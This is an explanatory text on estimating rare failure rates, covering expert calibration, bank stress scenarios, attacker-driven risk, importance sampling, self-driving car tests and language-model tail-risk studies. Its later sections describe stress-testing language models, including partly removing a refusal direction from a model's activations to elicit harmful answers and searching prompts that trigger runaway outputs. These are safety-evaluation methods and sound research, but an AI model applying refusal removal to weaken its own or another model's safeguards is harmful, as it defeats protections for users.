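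The error from assuming that failures are independent grows as safeguards get better. If two identical pumps each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million attempts. But if one failure in ten has a cause that stops both pumps, such as a bad batch of oil, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts, and the first estimate is too low by a factor of 100. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure and often allow for it with a "beta factor", the share of one component's failures that also disable its duplicate. Shared causes aren't always visible from a system's layout. deRitis (2025), in *Inconceivable*, a guide for risk managers at banks, warns that a "redundant" communication system may depend on the same supplier as the system it is meant to replace.

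### Asking experts

Many steps in a scenario have no records, so testers ask people who know the field. The best-known problem with their answers is the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a situation to be more probable when a detail is added, because the detail makes the story easier to believe. An added detail can never make a situation more probable, since every case that fits the detailed description also fits the simpler one.

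People can judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a broader event that includes it, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983. They asked one group for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year, and the average estimate was 2.2%. Another group gave an average of 3.1% for an earthquake in California causing a flood with as many deaths. Experts made the same error. At a 1982 forecasting conference, professional forecasters gave an average of 0.14% for a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, but 0.47% for the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. When doctors ranked the symptoms a patient with a given disease was likely to have, about nine in ten ranked a pair of symptoms as more likely than the less typical of the two alone.

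Critics have replied that some participants may take "probable" to mean "plausible", or may read the shorter description as excluding the detail. These readings may explain part of the result when people compare the two descriptions side by side. They are a less convincing explanation for the flood and diplomatic break experiments, where each person saw only one description and gave a percentage.

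Test scenarios are especially prone to this error because testers write them in enough detail for someone to run them. "A patient bleeds after a locum enters a painkiller at 3 a.m. while the blood thinner is listed under its Spanish name" sounds likelier than it is. Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked about men in a health survey, and 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for "over 55 and has had a heart attack" than for "has had a heart attack". When the question instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% of respondents made the error. So a tester can ask the pharmacist how many of 10,000 orders combine the painkiller with the blood thinner, then how many of those list the blood thinner under a foreign name, and continue adding details until they reach the full scenario.

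Another problem is that experts differ in how well they know the limits of their knowledge. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for measuring this, often called the classical model. Each expert answers the questions of interest and other questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know but the expert doesn't. For every quantity, the expert gives three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

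With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert would have about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four intervals. Suppose that another expert has 4, 6, 6 and 4, so that eight answers out of 20 lie outside ranges that should have held 18. The method measures the mismatch between the observed shares sᵢ and the expected shares pᵢ as

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

and then calculates how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by chance, treating 2 × 20 × I as a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The first expert scores 1 and the second about 0.006. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by answering "between zero and a billion". The organisers multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight in the combined answer, and an expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight at all. Information scores differ much less between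 experts than calibration scores do, so an expert can't make up for being wrong by being precise.

Overconfidence of this kind is common. In a review of 33 applications of the method, Abigail Colson and Cooke found that roughly seven in ten of the 320 experts had a calibration score below 0.05. It is harder to establish whether the weights improve the final answer, because nobody knows the true values of the quantities being estimated at the time of the study. Researchers therefore calculate the weights from some of the test questions and try them on the rest. Early attempts gave mixed results, but later, larger ones mostly favoured weighting over a simple average. These results only show skill on questions with known answers, and a pharmacist who is good at estimating last year's prescriptions has had no practice with an event that happens once in a century.

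### Severe but plausible: scenarios without a probability

Banking regulators need scenarios for events so rare and so varied that few regulators would defend a probability for them. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, US law required the Federal Reserve to test every year whether the largest banks could survive a deep recession. The Federal Reserve estimates each bank's losses in a hypothetical recession, and the result helps set how much capital the bank must hold. The scenario should be severe but plausible, and the Federal Reserve has gradually written down how it interprets this.

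The board adopted the latest rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one, and will now ask for public comment on the scenarios every year, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The final text largely follows a 2025 proposal, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That proposal, the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), explains the method in detail.

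The design starts from the common features of recessions since the Second World War. Staff first choose a path for unemployment. For other variables, a "guide" limits how far each may move, and the board picks a value within the limits. A published model of the economy then fills in national output, income and inflation so that they fit the rise in unemployment.

The guide for share prices centres on a fall of 50%, which the board can move by up to 10 percentage points in either direction, making the fall deeper after prices have risen. The board rejected a limit of 65% because no fall that large has occurred in the United States since the war, and a limit of 35% because it might be too mild for the public to take the test seriously in uncertain times. The guide for the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, sets a peak between 65 and 75, or 10 points above the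 starting level if that is higher. In four recent periods of stress, the index peaked at 61 on average and at 83 in the worst, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* follows the proposed guides and covers 13 quarters and 32 banks. In it, unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, share prices fall by about 58%, the VIX peaks at 72, and house prices fall by 30%. The board stresses that these figures are not a forecast.

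These limits make the scenario easier to predict, but they don't give it a probability. The board makes the recession harsher when the economy is booming and milder when banks have already taken their losses, so a "severely adverse" scenario isn't equally rare every year. The board also compared the share-price guide with its earlier scenarios. Between 2014 and 2025, the guide would have produced an average fall of 55%, compared with 52% in the scenarios the board used. This is evidence that the guide is consistent with past practice, but not much evidence of how likely such a fall is.

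Thomas Breuer and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of plausibility in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009). They measure how far a scenario lies from average conditions, taking account of how much each variable usually moves and which variables move together. For a scenario x, with historical averages μ and a matrix Σ of historical variances and covariances, this "Mahalanobis distance" is

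d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

An example with two variables shows what the matrix adds. Suppose that unemployment and house prices have a correlation of −0.6, so house prices tend to fall when unemployment rises. A scenario in which unemployment rises by three standard deviations and house prices fall by three has a distance of 3.4. If house prices rise by three standard deviations instead, the distance is 6.7. Each variable is equally far from its average in both scenarios, but the second combination is much less plausible because it goes against the usual pattern.

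Breuer and colleagues then set a maximum distance and search all scenarios within it for the one that costs the bank the most. With this search, the bank can't overlook a damaging scenario just because no one on the committee thought of that combination of values, but the search covers only the variables the committee included. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues used on aircraft, instead searches for the most probable failure.

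Converting the distance into a probability also requires an assumption about how the variables are distributed. If both followed a bell curve, conditions at least as far out as the first scenario would occur about once in 280 draws, and conditions at least as far out as the second about once in six billion. But extreme market movements are much more common than a bell curve implies, and variables that are normally almost unrelated tend to fall together in a crisis. The distance is therefore more useful for ranking scenarios than for estimating how often they will happen.

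History also limits both approaches. deRitis argues that real tail events have no meaningful precedent, and that plausibility is the wrong goal. He proposes that a bank list the assumptions it depends on, such as being able to borrow or having a working internet connection, and suppose that each one fails. In his example, a cyberattack on an internet provider also cuts off the bank's trading partners, traders lose their risk-management tools just as prices start to swing, and worried customers withdraw their deposits. This is a good way for a bank to look for weaknesses, but it would be a poor basis for a capital requirement. A regulator can always invent a disaster that ruins any bank, so unless scenarios have to be plausible, the required capital has no upper limit.

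### When an attacker picks the scenario

A car maker can use records to estimate how often a camera will face low sun, and improving the camera doesn't change that frequency. An attacker, however, may respond to the improvement. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies and researchers applied event-tree methods from engineering to terrorism, and a dispute followed over whether a probability of attack is meaningful. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that applying these methods to terrorism is generally unjustified because terrorists gather information and compare their options before they decide.

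For example, an airport might have one team of sniffer dogs, which can work in either the baggage hall or the cargo shed. The table gives invented figures for the share of bombs that would get through in each case.

| | Bomb in a passenger's bag | Bomb in cargo |
|---|---|---|
| **Dogs in the baggage hall** | 10% | 40% |
| **Dogs in the cargo shed** | 30% | 10% |

In the past, nine in ten attempts used a bag. An analyst who treats this as a fixed frequency calculates that 13% of bombs will get through if the dogs are in the baggage hall (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%) and 28% if they are in the cargo shed, so the airport puts the dogs in the baggage hall. An attacker who finds this out sends the bomb as cargo and succeeds 40% of the time, the worst result in the table. The calculation led the airport to the wrong choice even though the record of past attempts was accurate.

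One response is to leave out the attacker's choice and report only conditional results, here the four figures in the table. A test with injected bombs can measure these, and they stay valid when attackers change their habits, as long as the methods of hiding a bomb stay the same. A language model's attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce a failure, is also a conditional result. But conditional results aren't enough to decide how to spend a budget. A government that divides its money between airport screening and flood defences acts as if it had some estimate of how likely each danger is.

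A worst-case analysis assumes that the attacker will always find the weakest point. The worst figure is 40% with the dogs in the baggage hall and 30% with them in the cargo shed, so the airport should choose the shed. This method needs no probabilities, but it can waste money on an attack that nobody can carry out.

In game models, both sides choose. The airport can lower the attacker's chance of success below 30% by picking the dogs' location at random each day, with a 40% chance of the baggage hall and a 60% chance of the shed. A bomb in a bag then gets through with probability 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%, and a bomb in cargo with probability 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%. An attacker who knows these odds, but not where the dogs are today, gains nothing by preferring one route. Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley built a larger model of this type for bioterrorism in 2010.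 In it, the defender invests, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds, with chance affecting whether the attack works and how many people it harms. They demonstrated the model on made-up data. Anyone who applies such a model must specify what the attacker wants and knows.

Researchers disagree most sharply about how to account for the attacker's knowledge. One proposal keeps the event tree but asks intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of each attack. In a reply in the same journal, Brown and Cox (2011) write that this "may be worse than useless" when the attacker knows things that the analysts don't. Suppose that the attacker has obtained the dogs' rota and always picks the route they aren't guarding. Bombs then go by cargo on 40% of days and by bag on 60%. Analysts could estimate these shares perfectly and still calculate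 that 22% of bombs get through, because they would treat the attacker's choice as unrelated to where the dogs are that day. The true figure is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 30% = 34%. The same kind of error arose with the pharmacist and the order-checker, but here the attacker creates the dependence on purpose.

Brown and Cox's argument is strongest against single-number estimates of attack probability when attackers are well informed. It is weaker when attackers are impulsive, or when there are many small-scale attackers, such as card fraudsters, whose behaviour a bank can measure from week to week. Even those measurements go out of date when the bank changes its defences. Testers can avoid much of this problem by measuring how often the system fails given an attack and keeping the attack probabilities separate, so that others can replace those probabilities without repeating the test.

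### Checking the numbers

Analysts can catch many bad estimates by comparing them with each other and with known totals.

If categories don't overlap and together cover every case, their probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose that pharmacists, asked about each cause separately, attribute 40% of the checker's misses to foreign brand names, 35% to the comment box, 30% to simultaneous orders and 15% to everything else. These figures add up to 120%, and scaling them down to 100% would hide the problem. The pharmacists may have counted an order with a foreign name in the comment box twice, in which case the categories need new definitions, or they may have overestimated each cause because they considered it on its own. A total of exactly 100% doesn't show that the list is complete, because an expert who has forgotten a cause will divide its probability among the others.

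No sub-case may be given a higher probability than the category that contains it. If one expert estimates the probability of all dangerous pairs and another estimates the probability of those with a foreign name, their estimates can break this rule without either expert noticing. A short program can check for this by comparing every scenario with its parent category.

The estimates should also match independently recorded totals. Analysts estimate from the hospital's files that four dangerous orders a year get past both safeguards. If one in four patients who receive both drugs bleeds, staff should record about one such bleed a year. If they recorded six last year, chance is a poor explanation, because an average of one a year would produce six or more in only about 0.06% of years. Either an estimate is wrong or staff are counting bleeds with other causes. Agreement is weaker evidence when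 analysts have already adjusted their figures to fit the records. Wu and colleagues compared their simulated crashes with recorded ones, including how abruptly the struck car changed speed. They had also weighted the simulated crashes to match the recorded data, so a match on the features used for weighting proves little. The same problem arises when developers calibrate a traffic simulation against recorded crash rates.

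Finally, analysts can vary each uncertain figure across its plausible range and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the hospital will buy a second checker if more than one dangerous order a year gets past both safeguards. Before anyone looked at the files together, the number could have been anywhere from zero to five a year. Assuming independence gives 0.5, so the hospital would not have bought the checker, but the true figure is four, which is above the threshold. Paying someone to go through the files is therefore worthwhile. If the hospital would act only above ten a year, no degree of dependence between the checker and the pharmacist could change the decision, so the review would be unnecessary.

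## How is a real failure rate calculated from a test loaded with rare cases?

Testers use importance weights to correct for the extra rare cases in a test. The order-checker's test has only two kinds of order, so the calculation takes one line. In a driving simulator or a language model, every scenario can have its own weight, and the estimated failure rate can look precise but be badly wrong.

### Reweighting the order-checker's results

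The testers randomly set aside 200 of the 2,000 ordinary orders to train the graders. That leaves 1,800 ordinary orders, none of which contains the dangerous pair, and the 200 injected orders.

| | Orders in the test | Failures | Failure rate in the test | Share of real orders | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous pair** | 200 | 20 | 10% | 0.01% | 10 |
| **All other orders** | 1,800 | 9 | 0.5% | 99.99% | about 5,000 |
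| **Total** | 2,000 | 29 | 1.45% | 100% | about 5,010 |

The raw rate is 29 failures in 2,000 orders, or 1.45%. But the dangerous pair makes up only 0.01% of real orders, so the estimate of the real failure rate is

0.0001 × 10% + 0.9999 × 0.5% ≈ 0.50%.

Importance weights give the same answer. Orders with the pair make up 1 in 10,000 orders in real use and 1 in 10 in the test, so each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. Every other order has a weight of 0.9999 / 0.9, or about 1.11. The weights of the 29 failures add up to 20 × 0.001 + 9 × 1.11, or about 10, and dividing by the 2,000 orders gives 0.50%.

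Even if the checker had missed all 200 injected orders, the overall rate would have risen only to 0.51%. Many of the 5,000 other failures could also be less serious, such as needless alarms that a doctor dismisses in a second, while each missed pair may make a patient bleed. The hospital should therefore report the two kinds of failure separately, as about 10 missed pairs and about 5,000 other failures a year.

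The number of missed pairs a year is proportional to the pair's estimated frequency. If that estimate is ten times too low, the checker misses 100 pairs a year instead of 10, yet the overall failure rate is still only 0.51%. Chance variation in the test matters much less. With 20 failures in 200 orders, the 95% confidence interval for the conditional failure rate is about 6% to 15%, or 6 to 15 missed pairs a year. Injecting 2,000 orders would narrow this to roughly 9 to 11, but it wouldn't correct an error in the estimated frequency.

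### The general formula

A simulator has far too many possible scenarios to sort into a table. Testers instead draw n scenarios x₁, x₂, …, xₙ at random from a test distribution q that favours dangerous ones. If p is the reference distribution, and f(x) is 1 when the system fails in scenario x and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated failure rate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

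This is importance sampling, the correction that Uesato and colleagues used with their simulated body. Its estimate is unbiased, which means that the average over many repetitions of the test equals the true failure rate μ. To see why, consider one draw. It produces scenario x with probability q(x) and then contributes w(x) f(x), so its average contribution, summed over all possible scenarios, is

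Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = μ.

The q(x) cancels, so testers can make a scenario a thousand times more frequent without distorting the average.

The cancellation fails where q(x) is zero. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) gives the exact condition: q must be above zero for every scenario that can happen in use and makes the system fail. Testers may leave out scenarios that the system always handles, but they seldom know which those are, so the safe choice is to give every possible scenario some chance of being drawn.

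Testers must also know p(x) and q(x) for each failure they draw. A pharmacist who writes a test case can't say how likely it was to enter the test, so the case has no q(x) and no weight. Any failure it exposes can go on the list of defects to repair but not into the formula. The same is true of a failure that a search algorithm found by trial and error, unless the algorithm recorded the probability of each choice. If testers throw out some drawn scenarios because they look odd, they change q and make the weights wrong.

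The ideal test distribution would contain only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal μ, and a single draw would give the exact failure rate. Building this distribution requires knowing μ and where the failures lie, but many methods try to approximate it.

### Huge weights and missed failures

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in every individual test. Suppose that doctors type the dose into the comment box in 1% of real orders, and that the checker misreads all of these. The program that writes the test orders puts the dose there only once in 100,000 orders, so each such order has a weight of 0.01 / 0.00001 = 1,000. In a test of 1,000 orders, there is about a 1% chance that one appears. If it does, it adds 1,000 / 1,000 = 1, or 100%, to the estimated failure rate. In the other 99% of tests, the estimate leaves these failures out. The average over all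 tests is the correct 1%.

Statisticians often check for this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If 999 orders have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the 1,000 orders count for only about four equally weighted ones. The check misses the problem in the 99 tests out of 100 where the heavy order doesn't turn up, because all the weights then look normal.

Long simulations make extreme weights more likely because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If each disturbance is 1.05 times as likely in reality as in the test, the weight after 200 steps is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Delecki and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of random quantities unless the test distribution fits the failures well.

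The more dangerous error is to miss a whole group of failures in a test that still appears accurate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen, using a single random quantity that causes a failure if it is either very high or very low. For example, an automatic landing system might fail when the side wind is more than 4 standard deviations from the left or more than 3 from the right. If the wind follows a bell curve, the true failure probability is 0.138%, nearly all of it due to wind from the right.

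The testers know only about the failures caused by wind from the left, so they draw winds from a bell curve centred on a wind of 4 standard deviations from that side. Half of their draws cause a failure. After 10,000 draws, the weighted estimate is about 0.0032%, with a standard error of 2% of that value. The true rate is 44 times higher because strong winds from the right also cause failures. A wind from the right strong enough to cause a failure would turn up about once in 800 billion draws, with a weight of at least 485 million.

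The standard error is small because testers calculate it from the spread among the draws they have, all of which come from the same side. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer paper by much the same team, explains that the results look just as they would if the missed failures did not exist.

The cross-entropy method, which is commonly used, repeatedly moves the test distribution towards the failures it has found, so it can miss others. Arief and colleagues tried it on a two-dimensional problem with two separate failure regions. When the test distribution was a single bell curve, the method found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, even though the reported relative error was usually below 5%. It did well with two bell curves, but a tester would need to know that there were two regions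 to choose two curves.

Repeating the test doesn't reveal the error either. Delecki and colleagues simulated a controller that balances a pendulum and can let it fall to the left or to the right. They ran the cross-entropy method ten times, with 50,000 samples each time. It sampled falls to one side only, and its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread of 5 percentage points. The researchers knew the estimates were too low because they had also run ten million ordinary simulations. Their own method, which chooses each disturbance based on the pendulum's current position and speed, gave estimates that were only 4% too low.

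One safeguard is to draw part of the test from the reference distribution. If a share α of the scenarios comes from there, no weight can exceed 1/α. In the order-checker test, 90% of the orders are ordinary, so no weight is above 1.11. That test would have caught the comment-box failures, with about 18 such orders among the 1,800 ordinary ones. But even with ordinary orders included, the test could still miss a rare failure, such as a second dangerous pair that nobody thought to inject.

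Arief and colleagues propose a different safeguard, an upper bound on the failure rate. They assume that if a scenario makes the system fail, so does any scenario that is at least as extreme in every respect. If a car stops safely when the one ahead brakes hard at a distance of 20 metres, it must also stop safely when that car brakes more gently or is further away. Each safe run therefore implies that all milder scenarios are safe too. The method counts every scenario not shown to be safe in this way as a failure. A neural network then simplifies the boundary of the region these scenarios form, without excluding any of them, so that importance sampling can cover all parts of the region.

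In the two-dimensional problem, the upper bound was never below the true value. In a simulation of one car following another, calculating the bound to within about 1% took about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for ordinary sampling. The assumption is reasonable for distances and braking forces, but it makes little sense for drug orders, because a foreign brand name isn't a more extreme version of a domestic one.

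### The Michigan study: building traffic with realistic crashes

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, University of Michigan, October 2026) applies importance sampling to whole trips through city traffic. To find out how often a self-driving car would crash, the researchers first needed simulated traffic in which dangerous situations arise as often as on real roads.

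The simulation copies Mcity, the university's test track, with six intersections with traffic lights, three roundabouts and a stretch of main road. At each time step, every simulated driver picks an action at random, with probabilities that depend on the current positions and speeds of the vehicles. These probabilities come from recordings of human driving. But the recordings contain few crashes, so a model that matches them well in ordinary traffic can still get the crash rate wrong.

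The researchers therefore added human error. At each time step, a simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This can produce a dangerous cut-in, a run red light or a collision in a roundabout. The researchers then adjusted how often errors occur until the crashes matched the records. If Aₖᵢ is the contribution of error i to crashes of type k, and Iᵢ is the factor by which they multiply the frequency of that error, the simulated rate of crash type k should be

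R̂ₖ = Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ.

A program chooses the factors that bring these rates as close as possible to the recorded ones. The formula assumes that doubling an error doubles the crashes it causes, which holds only for small changes. So each factor has to stay between 0.5 and 2, and after each adjustment the researchers run the simulation again and recalculate.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the results. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and the mix of roads where crashes happened were also close to those in the records for Ann Arbor.

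The researchers had calibrated the simulation to these records, so the match shows only that the calibration worked. The simulated crashes may still happen for the wrong reasons, because different combinations of errors can add up to the same total. The researchers also had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation's.

Crash records also omit near misses, the dangerous moves that another driver escaped. A self-driving car in the simulation will face every dangerous move the simulated drivers make, including those a human would have escaped. If the simulation had twice as many dangerous moves as real traffic, and its drivers were twice as good at escaping them, its crash rate among human drivers would still match the real one, but it would be much harder for a clumsy self-driving car.

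### The Michigan study: hostile drivers and their weights

To make crashes more frequent than three in a million miles, Liu and colleagues turn one nearby driver hostile whenever there is an opportunity. At each time step, they calculate a "criticality" for every action u that each nearby driver could take in the current situation s:

V(u | s) = P(u | s) × P(crash | s, u).

An action's criticality is its natural probability multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash with the car under test. A swerve that would certainly cause a crash but that drivers almost never make can therefore have a lower criticality than a common lane change that is only moderately dangerous. The driver whose actions have the highest total criticality becomes the opponent for that step. The simulation raises the probabilities of this driver's dangerous actions and doesn't change how the other drivers behave.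 If no action could lead to a crash, all the drivers behave naturally.

Each changed probability adjusts the trip's weight. For example, a driver in the next lane might naturally have a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at a given moment, which the simulation raises to 1 in 10. If the driver cuts in, the researchers multiply the trip's weight by 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If the driver stays in lane, they multiply it by 0.9999 / 0.9, or about 1.11. These are the same two weights as in the order-checker example, but a trip contains many such moments. If the car survives this cut-in and later crashes because of a red-light runner whom the simulation made 200 times as likely, the crash has a weight of about 0.001 × 0.005, or five in a million.

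To estimate the chance of a crash, the researchers use a model of human driving as a stand-in for the car under test, so they don't need to know how the car's software works. But this makes the simulation concentrate on situations that are dangerous for a human driver. If the software has a rare weakness that no human shares, nothing in the method makes the situation that triggers it more frequent, and the estimate could miss it, just as the wind test missed failures from the right.

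### The Michigan study: results for Autoware

In the test, Autoware, open-source self-driving software that many academic groups use, drove about 3,500 laps of a fixed route, with different traffic each time. The weighted estimate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

Autoware made some mistakes that had little to do with hostile drivers. In a small roundabout, it got stuck after planning a detour around a car that had edged in, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The researchers reported the fault, and the developers fixed it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection during a green light because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red one. Its prediction software didn't account for traffic lights. In roundabouts, where it had the right of way, it often didn't brake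 for a pushy driver until that driver was already in its path.

The crash rate covers only part of the driving task. Autoware received the exact positions of all other road users, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by a camera or laser scanner overlooking someone. The simulated conditions were also mild, with daylight, dry weather and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. But the simulation records impacts at under 5 miles per hour, which human drivers often don't report. These differences probably don't explain a factor of 1,000, but they would matter for a car about as safe as a human driver.

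Autoware was also not a demanding test of the method. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, 100,000 miles of ordinary simulation would produce about 300 crashes, enough for a good estimate without any weights. A car hundreds of times safer would need importance sampling, but the weights would be much harder to control.

In a second test, the researchers graded Autoware on 14 skills, such as reacting to a car that cuts in, instead of estimating a crash rate. They wrote between 33 and 99 cases for each skill. For the cut-in, they extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and sorted the possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake. They dropped the trivial cases and those in which no driver could avoid a crash, then chose more hard cases than easy ones. Autoware drove each case three times and failed a skill if it collided even once.

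It passed 6 of the 14, including following another car, obeying traffic lights and stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk. It collided in 79% of runs when a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, and in 71% when an oncoming car drifted into its lane. It also failed the unprotected left turn, where it collided in under 3% of runs.

Hard cases are overrepresented within each skill, so these percentages don't estimate conditional failure rates. The researchers deliberately didn't weight the cases by how often each occurs, because they wanted to certify the car for the whole range.

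They also ran the two tests on the real Mcity track, mainly to show that this is possible. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's driving software met a robot carrying a dummy car and another carrying a dummy child, and passed all ten cases. A car running Autoware drove on the empty track among simulated traffic and crashed in several ways that the researchers had already seen in simulation.

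### Reweighting a language model's answers

Importance sampling also works for language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a fixed query, called the query's elicitation probability.

The researchers first gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

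Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers built a more harmful version of each model and drew answers from that instead. They recorded the model's internal activity, as long lists of numbers, while it read harmful and harmless requests, then averaged the lists for each kind of request. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction from the model's activity makes it refuse less often.

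The test samples answers from the modified model and weights each one using both models' probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. An answer's weight is the product, over all its tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the modified model's. Suppose the original model begins its answer to a request with "Sure" once in 1,000 times, the modified model does so half the time, and both have the same probabilities for the rest of the answer. An answer that begins with "Sure" then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of 1,000 sampled answers are harmful and all 100 have this weight, the original model's estimated probability of harm is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.02%.

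Small differences between the models multiply over hundreds of tokens, as they do over the steps of a simulation. A stronger modification produces more harmful answers but makes the weights vary more, which can worsen the estimate. To limit this variation, Angell and colleagues blend the two models' probabilities at each token, so that the modified model never rules out something the original could write. They can also let the modified model write only the beginning of an answer and have the original write the rest, where every ratio is 1. They search over these settings and the strength of the modification for the combination whose answers best match the original's harmful answers.

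With 1,000 answers per request, most of the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the researchers left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary answers included no harmful one. If the true probability is one in 100,000, 10,000 answers will include no harmful one about 90% of the time. The comparison therefore mostly covers probabilities above one in 10,000. The method also produces estimates far below that, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. If the original model gives a type of harmful answer that the modified model hardly ever gives, these very low estimates could be much too low.

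The wording of a request can greatly change its estimated failure rate. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, write 25 non-adversarial rephrasings of each of 309 requests. The request with an estimate of 5 in a trillion asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. When one rephrasing asked for ways to "belittle" someone, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose to 0.15%. This was the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rephrasing changes the estimate less. Still, a precise estimate for one wording is a poor predictor of how often a model will fail when thousands of users make the same request in their own words. To get a failure rate for real use, testers would also have to know how often users send each query.

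The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. The five models were small, did not reason at length before answering, and were given only single questions.

### Climbing through levels of severity

Subset simulation splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities, much as an event tree does, so it needs no weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system called RareTrap, which needs access only to a model's answers. The paper mainly studies a costly fault in which a model keeps writing until its answer reaches 20,000 tokens.

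RareTrap first needs a distribution of prompts. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a string of 40 tokens with the help of a small "surrogate" language model. The string need not make any sense. The climb then works as follows:

1. RareTrap sends 1,000 random prompts to the model and measures the length of each answer.
2. It keeps the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the first threshold, which a random prompt has a 10% chance of reaching.
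3. It makes small random changes to the 100 prompts to generate 900 new ones, and accepts a change only if the answer is still above the threshold.
4. It again keeps the top 100 and sets a higher threshold, and continues until at least 10% of the current answers reach 20,000 tokens.

For the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to reason at length, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About 33.5% of the prompts in the last group led to answers of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is

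0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only one or two such answers on average. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%. Nearly all of its longest answers contained no visible text, because hidden reasoning had used up the whole allowance.

The climb can miss failures too. It works if prompts that lead to very long answers resemble prompts that lead to fairly long ones. A prompt that causes an endless answer is hard to reach by small steps if its neighbours all get short ones. When Arief and colleagues tried a version of subset simulation on their problem with two failure regions, its estimates were 30% to 40% too low. Ties can also distort RareTrap's result, for instance when many answers have the same length and the threshold doesn't select exactly 10% of the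 answers.

Eshra and colleagues write that their probabilities are "controlled reference measures" and "not […] estimates of deployment prevalence". Users don't send random strings of tokens, and even among random strings the result depends heavily on the surrogate. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of an endlessly repetitive answer was 5% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. Both figures are valid, because each surrogate defines its own reference distribution. Such numbers can be used to compare models tested with the same surrogate. In one such comparison, the probability of an answer of 20,000 tokens ranged from about 0.1% to 100% across ten openly available models.

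### Testing the estimators

To test an estimator, researchers need to know the true failure rate in some case, and they usually find it by ordinary sampling on a very large scale. Eshra and colleagues did this for four combinations of model, surrogate and fault, and ran RareTrap five times on each. In all four, the average RareTrap estimate was within the 95% confidence interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover, and the 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may well lie outside that range.

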